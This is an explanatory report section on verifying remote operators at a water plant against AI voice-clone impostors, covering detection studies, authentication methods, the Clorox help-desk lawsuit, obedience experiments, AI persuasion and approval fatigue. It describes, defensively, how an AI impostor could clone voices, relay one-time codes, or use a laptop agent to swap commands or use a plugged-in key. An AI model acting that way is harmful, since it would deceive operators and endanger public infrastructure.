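Most of these experiments used strangers, so their results may not fully apply to gatekeepers, who often know their colleagues' voices well. Lavan and colleagues' listeners did not know the speakers, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's judgements the listener failed to identify the speaker by name. Familiarity changes how people hear a voice. *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) found that the brain represents such voices in finer detail. Tang and Groh also cite earlier studies in which people who knew a speaker were less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people.

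There are signs that this extends to clones. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these participants rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Those who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy and competent than the recordings, or about equal, while the strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends therefore seem to hear something that strangers miss. But these ratings of impressions don't show that friends would recognise a clone as fake. A supervisor taking a call at night could easily blame the difference on tiredness or a bad line.

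A more direct test found no such advantage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, asked 17 Mandarin speakers whether pairs of sentences came from the same person. Some voices belonged to acquaintances and others to strangers, and some pairs combined a real recording with a synthetic version of the same voice. Participants responded faster to familiar voices, but familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy. This result counts against assuming that colleagues have a useful advantage, but it cannot rule one out, because the study is a small pilot and used a tool designed for converting singing voices.

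Familiarity with an operator's voice might even make a supervisor easier to fool. A supervisor who knows the voice well can recognise it when the operator is hoarse, angry or calling from a noisy pump room, and may overlook the flaws in a clone for the same reason. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test familiar listeners properly before relying on them.

#### Training

Training has produced modest results at best. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that teaching people specific cues can help, but that short training does not make unaided listening reliable. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it. The researchers hope that better training could turn this sensitivity into correct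 answers, but a plant can't use the sensitivity yet.

Nearly all the passport officers in the 2014 study had taken a course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, and they still did no better than the public. The specialist examiners in the 2015 study did much better. White and colleagues could not tell whether this came from natural talent, training, or discussing decisions with co-workers. They recommend choosing staff by testing them, since some people make almost no errors on these tasks and others make many.

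Selecting staff for their ability to detect fakes would help most at a staffed gate, and may help less when a supervisor handles both visitors and calls. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people classified both synthetic faces and synthetic voices significantly better than chance. But the title indicates that the ability does not carry over from one to the other, so a supervisor chosen for skill at detecting synthetic faces may be only average at detecting synthetic voices.

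Warnings can also make people distrust genuine callers. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in several experiments. Listeners called these recordings human 81% of the time when the synthetic voices in the experiment were easy to spot, but only 62% of the time when the synthetic voices were clones. People seem to start doubting real voices after hearing convincing fakes, so a course that plays supervisors a series of excellent clones could lead them to refuse more genuine engineers.

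#### Detection software

Speaker verification, one of two kinds of voice software, checks whether a caller's voice matches a stored sample, and a clone is designed to match. In Tang and Groh's tests, the four most accurate speaker-verification models had error rates below 2% on real recordings. When tuned so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, the same models matched clones to the people they imitated in about 95% to 97% of cases, compared with 59% for human listeners. A system installed to keep impostors out of a plant could therefore be easier to fool with a clone than the plant's human supervisor.

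Deepfake detectors instead look for signs that a voice is synthetic. According to Barrington and colleagues, forensic methods outperform people at some of this work, but they typically analyse a recording afterwards, whereas the supervisor needs an answer during the call. A live detector would also have to be extremely accurate, because staff would learn to ignore it if it often raised false alarms, and missed clones would give them false confidence. A plant cannot assume that software will catch what people miss, since Bhatti and colleagues cite a study in which people and automated detectors had similar weaknesses.

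Companies that sell synthetic voices could watermark them with signals that software can detect but listeners can't hear. This would help against careless impostors who use an ordinary commercial service. Others would switch to a service that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark would not show that the caller was human.

### How a gatekeeper should use recognition

Recognition is still useful against an impostor who uses neither a voice clone nor a disguise. In Barrington and Farid's first version, listeners correctly said that two real speakers were different people 85.7% of the time, even though the researchers had paired similar-sounding voices. A stranger who calls and claims to be the engineer will often fail this test, which takes the supervisor no extra effort. A guard at the gate who knows the engineer personally has even better evidence.

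Listening to the voice can also alert the supervisor to an impostor. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be different people about 20% of the time, but made that judgement about two real recordings of the same person only 8% of the time. If the engineer sounds wrong, the supervisor has good reason to look further, but not enough to refuse outright. The real engineer may have a cold, and a rule that turned away everyone who sounded odd would also keep out people the plant needs.

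The more dangerous mistake is to let a familiar voice replace a check. A supervisor who skips the usual callback because "it was obviously him" has made the error that a voice clone is designed to cause. Supervisors should never shorten the procedure because a caller sounds right.

Suspecting an impostor may not be enough to stop one. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied with the caller even after saying they were suspicious. A supervisor who has doubts therefore needs a set next step that does not depend on winning an argument with the caller.

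## How identity can be verified without relying on recognition

Verifying identity means checking for something an impostor cannot supply. An impostor cannot see a code that exists only on a card in the engineer's wallet, forge a cryptographic signature without the right key, or easily redirect a call that the supervisor places to the engineer's own phone. Each of these checks has weak points that a plant should know before relying on it.

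In July 2025, NIST finished the first major revision of its digital identity guidelines since 2017 (NIST, 2025). *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the volume on authentication (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), sets the rules for logging in to US government systems over a network. Other organisations may also adopt these rules. They forbid voice comparison. They allow fingerprints and faces only in combination with a physical device, partly because such traits are not secret and anyone can photograph a face.

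### Why a conversation alone cannot prove identity

Asking harder questions on the phone will not solve the supervisor's problem, and Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) explain why in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*. They studied people who must communicate with a remote server through a computer that an attacker controls, as can happen in online banking or internet voting. They modelled people, computers and devices as points joined by links, and worked out which arrangements allow secure communication.

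In the plant's case, the engineer is the person and the plant is the server. Suppose everything the engineer sends or receives passes through a system the impostor controls, which can read, block, change and invent messages. Suppose also that the engineer and the plant share no secret beforehand. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Imagine a procedure that lets the plant accept the real engineer. It consists of messages in both directions, after which the plant says yes.
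2. The engineer can build those messages only from public facts, from what the plant has sent during the exchange, from random values made up on the spot, and from private knowledge that the plant does not share.
3. The impostor knows the public facts too and sees everything the plant sends. It can invent its own random values and its own "private knowledge", because the plant has nothing to compare them with.
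4. The impostor can therefore play the engineer's part from beginning to end, and its messages will look as valid to the plant as the engineer's would.
5. A plant that accepts the engineer must then also accept the impostor, and a plant that refuses the impostor must also refuse the engineer.

The argument holds however clever the procedure is or how much encryption it uses. Basin and colleagues call the result folklore but knew of no published proof. They prove it in full for keeping a message secret and note that the same idea works for proving who sent it.

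On the night call, the impostor doesn't need to intercept anything, because the real engineer is asleep. If the supervisor and the engineer have agreed on nothing in advance and the supervisor relies only on the call itself, the argument applies in full.

It also shows that it would help if the plant and the engineer agreed on a secret in advance, if they used a route that the impostor does not control, or if the engineer carried a trusted device that keeps a secret. A public key that the plant recorded earlier also counts as a prior arrangement, because it derives from a secret on the engineer's device. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) extend the result to AI agents. They prove that reliable human approval of an agent's actions requires a trusted device or its equivalent outside the agent's control, though this is not sufficient.

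### Calling back on a number already on file

The supervisor ends the call and calls the engineer on the number in the plant's own records. If the engineer knows nothing about a pump fault, the first caller was an impostor. If the engineer confirms the request, the supervisor knows that whoever answered that phone approves of it.

A callback works because it uses a separate channel, a route to the real operator that the requester neither chose nor controls. A number that the caller offers, or one that the supervisor reads off the phone's display, may lead back to the impostor. Even when the supervisor calls the number in the plant's records, the check fails if somebody has altered the records, if the phone company has moved the number to an attacker's SIM card, or if a thief answers the engineer's phone.

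Because of such weaknesses, the phone network is the only means of authentication that Temoshok and colleagues classify as restricted. An organisation that sends codes by call or text message must accept that the risk will probably grow, offer users an alternative, and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. It should also check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before relying on a number.

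The supervisor should read out the whole request, including the side gate, and have the engineer confirm each part. If the supervisor only asks "Are you dealing with the pump?", the engineer may say "yes" because they are dealing with a different pump, or because the impostor has just called them claiming to be from the plant.

Even then, the engineer's "yes" does not show whose computer is waiting to connect. The engineer may have asked for a session while an attacker is trying to get in under the same name. The plant can reduce this risk by giving the engineer a random code over the phone, which the engineer then types into the waiting session. Under the guidelines, the code has at least six digits, works once and expires within ten minutes. They do not allow the plant to send it by email, because a mailbox may be protected only by a password.

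An older variant asked users to compare a code on two screens and tap "approve". Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept it, because people can approve without comparing anything. Attackers had sent users repeated requests, and some users approved one just to make the requests stop.

### A secret agreed in advance

The plant could give each engineer a printed card of numbered random codes. The supervisor asks for code 14, checks the answer and crosses it off. A correct answer shows that the caller has the card or got the code from someone who does.

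The guidelines call these look-up secrets and require at least six digits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an impostor who gets two guesses has a 1 in 500,000 chance of guessing it. The guidelines allow up to 100 consecutive failures before a system must disable the card, and 100 guesses at one code would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

Theft is a bigger danger than guessing. The check works only if nobody but the engineer and the plant knows the code, and someone could photograph the card or copy the plant's list without anyone noticing. The guidelines therefore require services to store the codes in hashed form, a scrambled version that lets a computer check an answer without keeping the code itself. A paper list in the supervisor's drawer has no such protection. A password shared by the whole night shift is weaker still, because it doesn't identify which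 of them is calling.

An impostor can also ask for a code. It calls the engineer, claims to be calling from the plant, and repeats to the supervisor whatever the engineer reads out. This is a form of phishing, which means tricking people into giving their credentials to someone posing as the party entitled to check them. Single-use codes do not prevent it, because the impostor uses the code before the engineer does. The plant can tell engineers never to read a code to anyone who calls them, but an engineer woken at night may forget.

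Basin and colleagues describe how codes can protect the content of a message as well as identify the caller. In code voting, the election authority sends each voter a sheet with a different random code for every candidate. The voter types the chosen candidate's code into a computer that an attacker may control. The attacker cannot tell which candidate the code stands for or produce a valid code for another one.

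A plant could print a sheet with separate codes for opening the side gate, viewing pump 3 and restarting pump 3. An impostor that overheard the restart code could not use it to open the gate, but could still use it later to restart the pump. The method covers only actions listed in advance, which may be an advantage when a request comes in the middle of the night.

### A hardware key

A hardware security key is a small device that proves it holds a secret without revealing it. When the plant enrols the engineer, the device creates two matching keys, keeps the private key inside and gives the public key to the plant. When the engineer asks for a session, the plant sends a fresh random number. The engineer enters a PIN or presses a button, and the device signs the number. The plant uses the public key to check the signature.

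The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature. To resist phishing, the device also ties its response to the system or connection the engineer is using. If the engineer logs in to a fake copy of the plant's website, the response won't work on the real one, even if the engineer doesn't notice the fake. Codes that people read out or type by hand lack this protection because nothing ties them to one system or connection. Temoshok and colleagues therefore do not count any such code, including one sent to a phone, as phishing-resistant.

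Their guidelines set three levels of assurance:

| Level | What the user must prove | Resistance to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of one authenticator, such as a password | Not required |
| 2 | Two different factors, such as a password and a device | The service must offer it as an option |
| 3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware | Required |

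A remote session that can change the water supply seems to call for level 3.

A valid signature proves that the engineer's device took part in this login. The plant still assumes that the engineer has the device and that the public key on file came from it. A thief would also need the PIN, and the guidelines allow no more than ten wrong tries in a row. If the engineer gives someone both the device and the PIN, that person can pass the check, and the guidelines explicitly state that they do not protect against deliberate sharing.

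An AI agent on the engineer's laptop might try to use a key that the engineer has left plugged in. Level 3 makes this harder by requiring a deliberate act for each login, such as pressing a button on the device. An agent that works with the engineer's permission should identify itself with an on-behalf-of token instead.

The key, like an agent's token, can't be used in a voice call, so the engineer has to submit the request through the plant's system.

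### Tying approval to the exact action

A login shows who opened a session, but not who gave the commands that followed. An impostor that controls the engineer's laptop can wait for a genuine login and then issue its own commands. It can also show the engineer one request while it submits another. The engineer therefore needs to approve each important action separately, on a display that the laptop cannot alter.

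Basin and colleagues set out a protocol for this that uses a device with a small screen. The device and the server share a secret key, *k*. Applied to the plant, it works as follows:

1. The engineer types a message, *m*, into the laptop: "restart pump 3". The laptop passes it to the device.
2. The device calculates a code, *h(k, m)*. The function *h* combines the key and the message in such a way that nobody without the key can work out the code.
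3. The device displays both the message and the code.
4. The engineer reads the message and, if it is correct, types the code into the laptop.
5. The laptop sends the message and the code to the plant, which calculates the code again from its own copy of the key and compares the two.

If the laptop changes the message to "stop pump 3" before passing it to the device, the wrong words appear on the device's screen and the engineer withholds the code. If the laptop changes the message afterwards, the code no longer matches and the plant rejects the request. The laptop can still read the message or block it, so the protocol doesn't guarantee secrecy or delivery. Basin and colleagues verified the protocol's authenticity claim with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols.

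This definition of authenticity allows the same message to be delivered twice, so a plant should include a request number and an expiry time in each message. Without them, the laptop could save the message for tonight's approved restart and send it again next week, while someone is repairing the pump.

The supervisor also needs a trustworthy display. If the approval screen shows the requester's own description, such as "routine pump check", the supervisor may unknowingly approve a different command. The plant's software should generate the description from the command the controller will carry out, and include the equipment, the new setting and how long the change will last. The screen should run on a computer that the remote session cannot reach.

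Separate approval still relies on people reading what they approve, and they may stop reading when requests come too often. A small screen also cannot show a long change to a controller's program. Separate approval makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious harm, such as changing a chemical dose.

### Appearing in person

Asking the engineer to come in defeats an impostor that exists only on the phone. A visit also lets the engineer and the plant communicate without going through the impostor's system. It shows that someone who matches the plant's record of the engineer is present, as far as the guard can tell.

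An AI impersonating an authorised operator can have a human accomplice, and a guard who does not know the operator might accept a lookalike with a stolen badge. Requiring a PIN and a fingerprint as well as the badge makes this harder.

The plant also has to confirm that the engineer who visited is the one making the remote request. Showing a badge at ten o'clock does not prove who opens a remote session at eleven. If the engineer is already on site, it is usually better for them to work from a terminal there and leave the remote session closed.

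Most facilities could not require a visit every time a pump needs attention, so in-person checks are more useful for setting up the other methods.

### Enrolment and recovery

The plant recorded the phone number, the list of codes and the public key earlier. Anyone who can change those records can impersonate the engineer to the plant's systems, so even a strong key is no more secure than the procedure for replacing a lost one.

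Recovery is difficult because, as in the impossibility argument, an engineer who has lost their only key no longer shares a secret with the plant. On the phone, they are in the same position as an impostor who claims to have lost the key. They need to prove their identity in a way they arranged before the loss, or come in person.

Temoshok and colleagues want services to encourage every user to keep at least two separate means of authentication. A user who loses one can then log in with another and add a replacement, provided the login meets the strength required for the account or for the new device, whichever is lower. The guidelines also treat changing the phone number that receives codes as adding a new authenticator. The service must then notify the user through a channel independent of the change, so that the real engineer can object.

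A user who can no longer log in at the required level has to go through account recovery. The guidelines recognise several methods:

- a long random code that the user saved offline at enrolment
- a code that the service sends to an address already on file
- a code that the service sends to a trusted person whom the user named earlier
- a repeat of the original identity check

To recover access at level 2, users must provide two codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and use an authenticator they still have, or repeat the identity check. Recovery always triggers a notification.

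The recovery rules for level 3 are less strict than its login requirements suggest. If the user proved their identity to the highest standard, in a supervised session on site, recovery requires a biometric comparison with the sample from that session. For other level 3 accounts, the level 2 methods are enough, so two recovery codes can replace a hardware key that cannot be copied. A plant whose controls could endanger the public has good reason to require an in-person visit for every recovery.

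#### The Clorox lawsuit

The guidelines also let organisations handle recovery through a human agent, if they analyse the risk and document the method. Help desks often do this job, and a lawsuit in California describes a case in which it went badly wrong.

Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 that forced it to take systems offline and process orders by hand. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for $380 million. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the suit alleges that staff repeatedly reset passwords and second factors for callers without checking who they were. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the filing includes three partial transcripts of such calls.

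Cognizant rejects the claims. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue. That ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

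If Clorox's allegations are true, it had told Cognizant's help desk never to reset credentials without verifying the caller, and in January 2023 it had instructed staff to use a dedicated verification tool. A Clorox manager met Cognizant's managers every week. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff were following the rules, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. Meetings and assurances are poor evidence of what happens on a call. Clorox could have learned more by having someone call the desk without warning and ask for a reset.

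The help desk also seems to have had too much power. According to Clorox, it could replace an employee's password, reset the second factor and change the phone number on the account. Two factors offer little extra protection if one person can replace both. Staff were also supposed to email the employee and the employee's manager after a reset, but allegedly did not. An automatic email would have warned them even if the agent skipped a step.

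Even the official fallback was weak. When the verification tool was unavailable, staff were supposed to ask for the manager's name and the account username, which an intruder might find in a company directory. According to the suit, the hackers did not have to answer even those questions, so imitating a voice would have gained them nothing.

#### Recovery at the plant

A water utility can avoid much of this by not letting the night supervisor replace credentials. An engineer who loses a key overnight uses a spare, or another engineer takes over the job. The utility cancels the lost key immediately. Temoshok and colleagues judge that failing to cancel a compromised credential usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake.

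The next day, the engineer comes in and a member of staff who did not take the night call issues a new key. The utility notifies the engineer and a manager about the new key, using contact details that nobody has changed recently. Temoshok and colleagues accept that recovery may involve long waits, because people seldom need it. The delay is tolerable only if the plant has arranged spare keys and a second engineer beforehand. Otherwise, a supervisor with a failing pump will be strongly tempted to make an exception.

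First enrolment needs the same care. If the plant mails a new engineer's key to an address that arrived by email, the key is only as trustworthy as that email. It is safer to hand over the key in person, after someone has checked the engineer's documents against the hiring records.

### Genuine operators who mean harm or act under threat

An engineer who passes every check may still intend to damage the plant, or may be acting under threat, and a signature made under threat passes verification like any other. Temoshok and colleagues concede that when users collude with attackers, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective".

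Verification still makes the attack much harder. Without it, an impostor needs only a name and perhaps a voice sample, and an AI system could try the same call at hundreds of plants in one night. Verification forces the attacker to steal a credential, or to bribe, threaten or deceive one of the few people who hold one. An AI system might attempt some of this remotely, but each attempt gives somebody a chance to report it. A dishonest engineer also knows that the plant's records will show whose key approved the command.

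Authorisation has to address the remaining risk. The supervisor can check whether pump 3 is reporting a fault and whether the requested action would fix it. This also helps when an honest engineer has been misled, for example by a false alarm. For the most dangerous actions, the plant can require approval from a second engineer in a different place, so that an attacker has to corrupt or coerce two people. The second approval adds little protection if that engineer always agrees with the first.

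A plant that already uses code cards can add a duress code, which appears to work normally but warns the supervisor that the engineer is under threat. It is cheap, but an attacker who knows about it can demand to know which code is which, and an engineer may use it by mistake or forget it under stress. The plant also has to decide in advance how the supervisor will respond. An abrupt refusal could endanger the engineer, so the supervisor needs a believable reason for delay, such as a fault in the remote connection, while someone calls the police.

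## What gives a human gatekeeper real authority to refuse

A check keeps an impostor out only if the supervisor refuses a requester who fails it, and if the gate and the session then stay closed. The plant's rules probably give the supervisor formal authority to decide, but a person can have formal authority without effective authority, which is the practical ability to refuse. Clorox's help desk staff had formal authority to turn anyone away, yet they allegedly reset passwords for whoever asked.

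Effective authority depends on five conditions:

| Condition | What to ask about the plant |
|---|---|
| Information independent of the requester | Can the supervisor check the story without relying on anything the caller provides? |
| Time | Can the request wait while the supervisor checks? |
| A control the lock actually obeys | If the supervisor refuses, do the gate and the session stay closed? |
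| No penalty for a reasonable refusal | What happened to the last person who kept a genuine engineer waiting? |
| Someone to consult | Whom can the supervisor call at three in the morning? |

Most of the evidence for them comes from nurses, students and programmers, whose situations match a plant supervisor's only in part.

### Orders by telephone

In an experiment that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug. None of the nurses had met him. The label on the box set a maximum of 10 mg a day, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to take medication orders by telephone. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. According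 to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 were ready to give the overdose, which was actually a harmless placebo, when a hidden observer stopped them.

Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, which would have justified a refusal. The rest noticed but trusted the caller's rank as a doctor and assumed the dose must be safe.

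Another 33 nurses and student nurses read a description of the call, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because they worked at a different hospital, most were students, and nobody was pressing them for an answer. Still, a manager who asks supervisors whether they would turn away an engineer they had doubts about should not put much faith in the answers.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses and got almost the opposite result:

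| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real doctor whose name they knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult them freely |
| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but three things changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. JoVE, a publisher of scientific and teaching videos, credits the chance to discuss the order with others. Knowing the dangers of too much Valium may have mattered just as much. The doctor's name seems the least likely explanation, since a familiar name should make an order more convincing. This is mildly good news for the plant, because an impostor would also use a name the supervisor knows.

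### Information from outside the request

The nurses who knew Valium could judge the order using knowledge that did not come from the caller. The supervisor can do the same by checking the pump's own readings and the maintenance schedule, and by calling the engineer back. Without these checks, the supervisor can judge only how legitimate the request appears, which an impostor controls.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, measured how much a robot's appearance affects whether people let it into a building. They placed a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, and a hidden operator had it ask people on their way in, "Would you let me in?" In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, a fictional food delivery company, and added that it was making a delivery.

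| Who met the robot | Let in the plain robot | Let in the "delivery" robot |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 3 of 16 | 16 of 21 |
| A group | 10 of 14 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise gave people an explanation of what the robot was for, which had bothered them about the undisguised robot, but it didn't prove who had sent the robot or what else it was carrying. A caller who reports a pump fault gives the supervisor the same kind of explanation. Whether people thought the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled made no significant difference to whether they helped it.

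These samples are small, so with 3 people out of 16, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. The participants were mostly students going home, and checking visitors was not their job. However, signs at the doors told them not to let strangers follow them in, and an email had warned them about thieves less than a week before. People who work in a secure area may do no better. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test from 1999, when airport security was looser, in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

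One group at the dormitory asked the robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card that opens the door. This was the right question, but the robot repeated its request instead of answering, and they let it in. They had no rule for what to do if it didn't answer. The supervisor's procedure should treat an unanswered question as a failed check, because otherwise a caller can get past it by changing the subject.

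### Persuasive AI callers

An AI impostor can also argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The first three measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on policy questions, on a 0-to-100 scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

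In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people who had a duty to refuse, so their results do not show that an AI system could talk a guard out of following a rule. Their participants had volunteered for a conversation and could change their minds with almost no consequences. A supervisor instructed to call the engineer back before opening any session has a duty that does not depend on the supervisor's opinion. Even if the caller is entirely convincing about the pump, the supervisor still has to call back.

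The findings matter much more if the rule leaves room for judgement. A rule such as "Call back unless the matter is urgent" invites the caller to argue about urgency, and the supervisor is poorly placed to judge that argument. In the experiments, conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A supervisor listening to a long technical explanation of why this pump cannot wait should therefore not expect to notice which parts are invented.

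It is unclear how much of their advantage the AI systems would keep in a phone call. They wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so speech imposes a similar limit. But a night supervisor would still find it hard to resist a caller who matches the best debaters in the world, and a text chat with the control room would not impose that limit.

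The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading matters less for the plant than for a political campaign, because an impostor needs the supervisor's agreement only once.

The plant can give callers less chance to argue by taking requests on a short form with fields for the equipment, the action and the reason. It can also tell supervisors to hang up before they start checking, so that they are not listening to reasons to skip the callback.

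### Time to check

Calling back and checking the pump's readings take minutes. If the supervisor has to answer while the caller waits on the line, they can only go by whether they recognise the caller.

Direct evidence on time pressure is thin. Dr Smith's hurry probably made it harder for the nurses to stop and ask someone, but every nurse heard that he was in a hurry, so the experiment can't show how much this contributed. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, students took part in a simulated emergency where an actor playing a senior anaesthetist kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Students with more to think about challenged the doctor more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But a heavy mental load is different from a deadline, and a busy student still had time to speak.

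The argument for this condition is therefore mainly practical, because a check is useless if the supervisor has no time to complete it. The rule should provide that time. If the supervisor has to ask each caller for a few minutes, the caller can refuse, or can make the supervisor feel responsible for whatever happens to the pump in the meantime. It is easier for the supervisor to insist on calling back first when the rule doesn't let them open a session until they have.

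### A control that the lock obeys

Residents could keep the robot out by refusing to help, because the dormitory doors closed too quickly for it to follow anyone in. It needed somebody to hold the door or press the button that opens it for wheelchair users, and 13 of the 16 lone residents who met the plain robot did neither.

One resident's refusal did not keep the robot out. When he heard it, he froze, then ran to fetch the security guard, who knew about the experiment and let them both in. Booth and colleagues counted this as a refusal, which accurately describes only the resident's response.

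A supervisor's refusal can fail in similar ways. The day manager may also be able to open the gate from a phone, or the vendor that maintains the pumps may have its own connection. A refusal also has no effect if the controllers are directly on the internet, as they were in the July 2026 attacks. The plant should list every route to the gate and the control system, then find out which of them still work after the supervisor has refused. It also needs to know whether the supervisor can end an open session. A disconnect button that only sends a request to the remote computer works only if that computer complies.

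Overrides are sometimes necessary because supervisors make mistakes. A manager who can overrule the supervisor should have to complete the same checks, and should see that the supervisor has refused and why. Otherwise an impostor whom the supervisor has refused can call the manager instead.

### Refusing without being punished

The nurses told Hofling's team that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Nurses therefore routinely broke the rule against telephone orders, and following it could make their working lives unpleasant. In a 2020 simulation reported by Simply Psychology, an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 hospital teams the wrong drug order for a child. Half the teams followed it, and they did so more often when the actor was more domineering. The researchers did not vary that behaviour in a controlled way, so the link may have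 other causes.

At a plant, ordinary feedback tends to punish refusals, even if nobody intends it. An engineer whom the supervisor kept waiting at three in the morning complains the next day, but the supervisor may never learn that turning away an impostor prevented an attack. After a year of this, a conscientious supervisor could reasonably conclude that checking callers causes only trouble.

Management can support a supervisor's authority to refuse by judging each refusal on what the supervisor knew at the time. If nobody answered the callback and the supervisor kept the session closed, that was the right decision even if the caller turns out to have been the engineer. Senior staff have to accept refusal on the same terms, because once a director gets through by being annoyed, everyone on the night shift learns that pressure can override the rule.

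Supervisors should be protected when they refuse access reasonably, after doing the checks. If refusals never had consequences, a supervisor could avoid all risk by turning everyone away, and a genuine engineer would be unable to reach a failing pump. The protection should not cover someone who refused because they disliked the engineer or did not want to get up.

An impostor may also offer to take the blame. Dr Smith promised to sign for the drug himself. JoVE cites a 1995 study in which nurses who refused such orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. An impostor risks nothing by saying "I'll take full responsibility", so the gatekeeper should not treat it as a reason to open the session.

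### Someone to consult

In Rank and Jacobson's study, nurses could talk to colleagues, and nearly all of them refused. But at the dormitory, groups let in the plain robot much more often than people alone did. In the hospital simulation, half of the teams followed the wrong order despite having several professionals in the room.

Other people's behaviour probably explains part of the difference. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Of 740 participants, 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage, and group pressure to disobey was among the factors that influenced whether they did. Refusing is easier when a companion objects, but it seems rude if the companion laughs and holds the door.

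People in a group can also each assume that somebody else will deal with the problem. In 15 of the dormitory trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either at the time or in the interview afterwards. In 13 of those 15 trials, they helped it through the door. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents may have assumed someone else would act on the danger, since the university had staff and guards to look after them.

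The supervisor therefore needs a particular colleague to call, who knows that answering such calls is part of the job. It helps if that colleague is somewhere else and has not heard the caller. Opening with "it's Martin, he sounds fine" would leave the colleague little to judge, so the supervisor should start with the facts ("someone wants a session to pump 3, and the engineer's phone goes unanswered") and give no opinion until the colleague has given theirs.

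### Approval by habit

A supervisor can have all five of these and still approve requests without reading them. Software developers who work with AI agents provide unusually good data on this, because their tools record every answer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

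A 97% approval rate could be correct if 97% of the commands are harmless. To test whether people refuse harmful commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic was introducing to replace these prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

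Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, so they might have read more carefully on their own projects. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the kind of people, the work and the lack of risk stayed the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier called the problem "approval fatigue".

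A night supervisor who gets two requests a month is in little danger of approving one by reflex, but a supervisor who approves forty routine sessions a shift probably is in danger of doing so, and the next request may come from an impostor. The plant can reduce this risk by asking the supervisor less often. It can authorise routine work in advance, for a named engineer and a fixed period, and use software to refuse requests that plainly break a rule. The supervisor then sees only requests that need a decision. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

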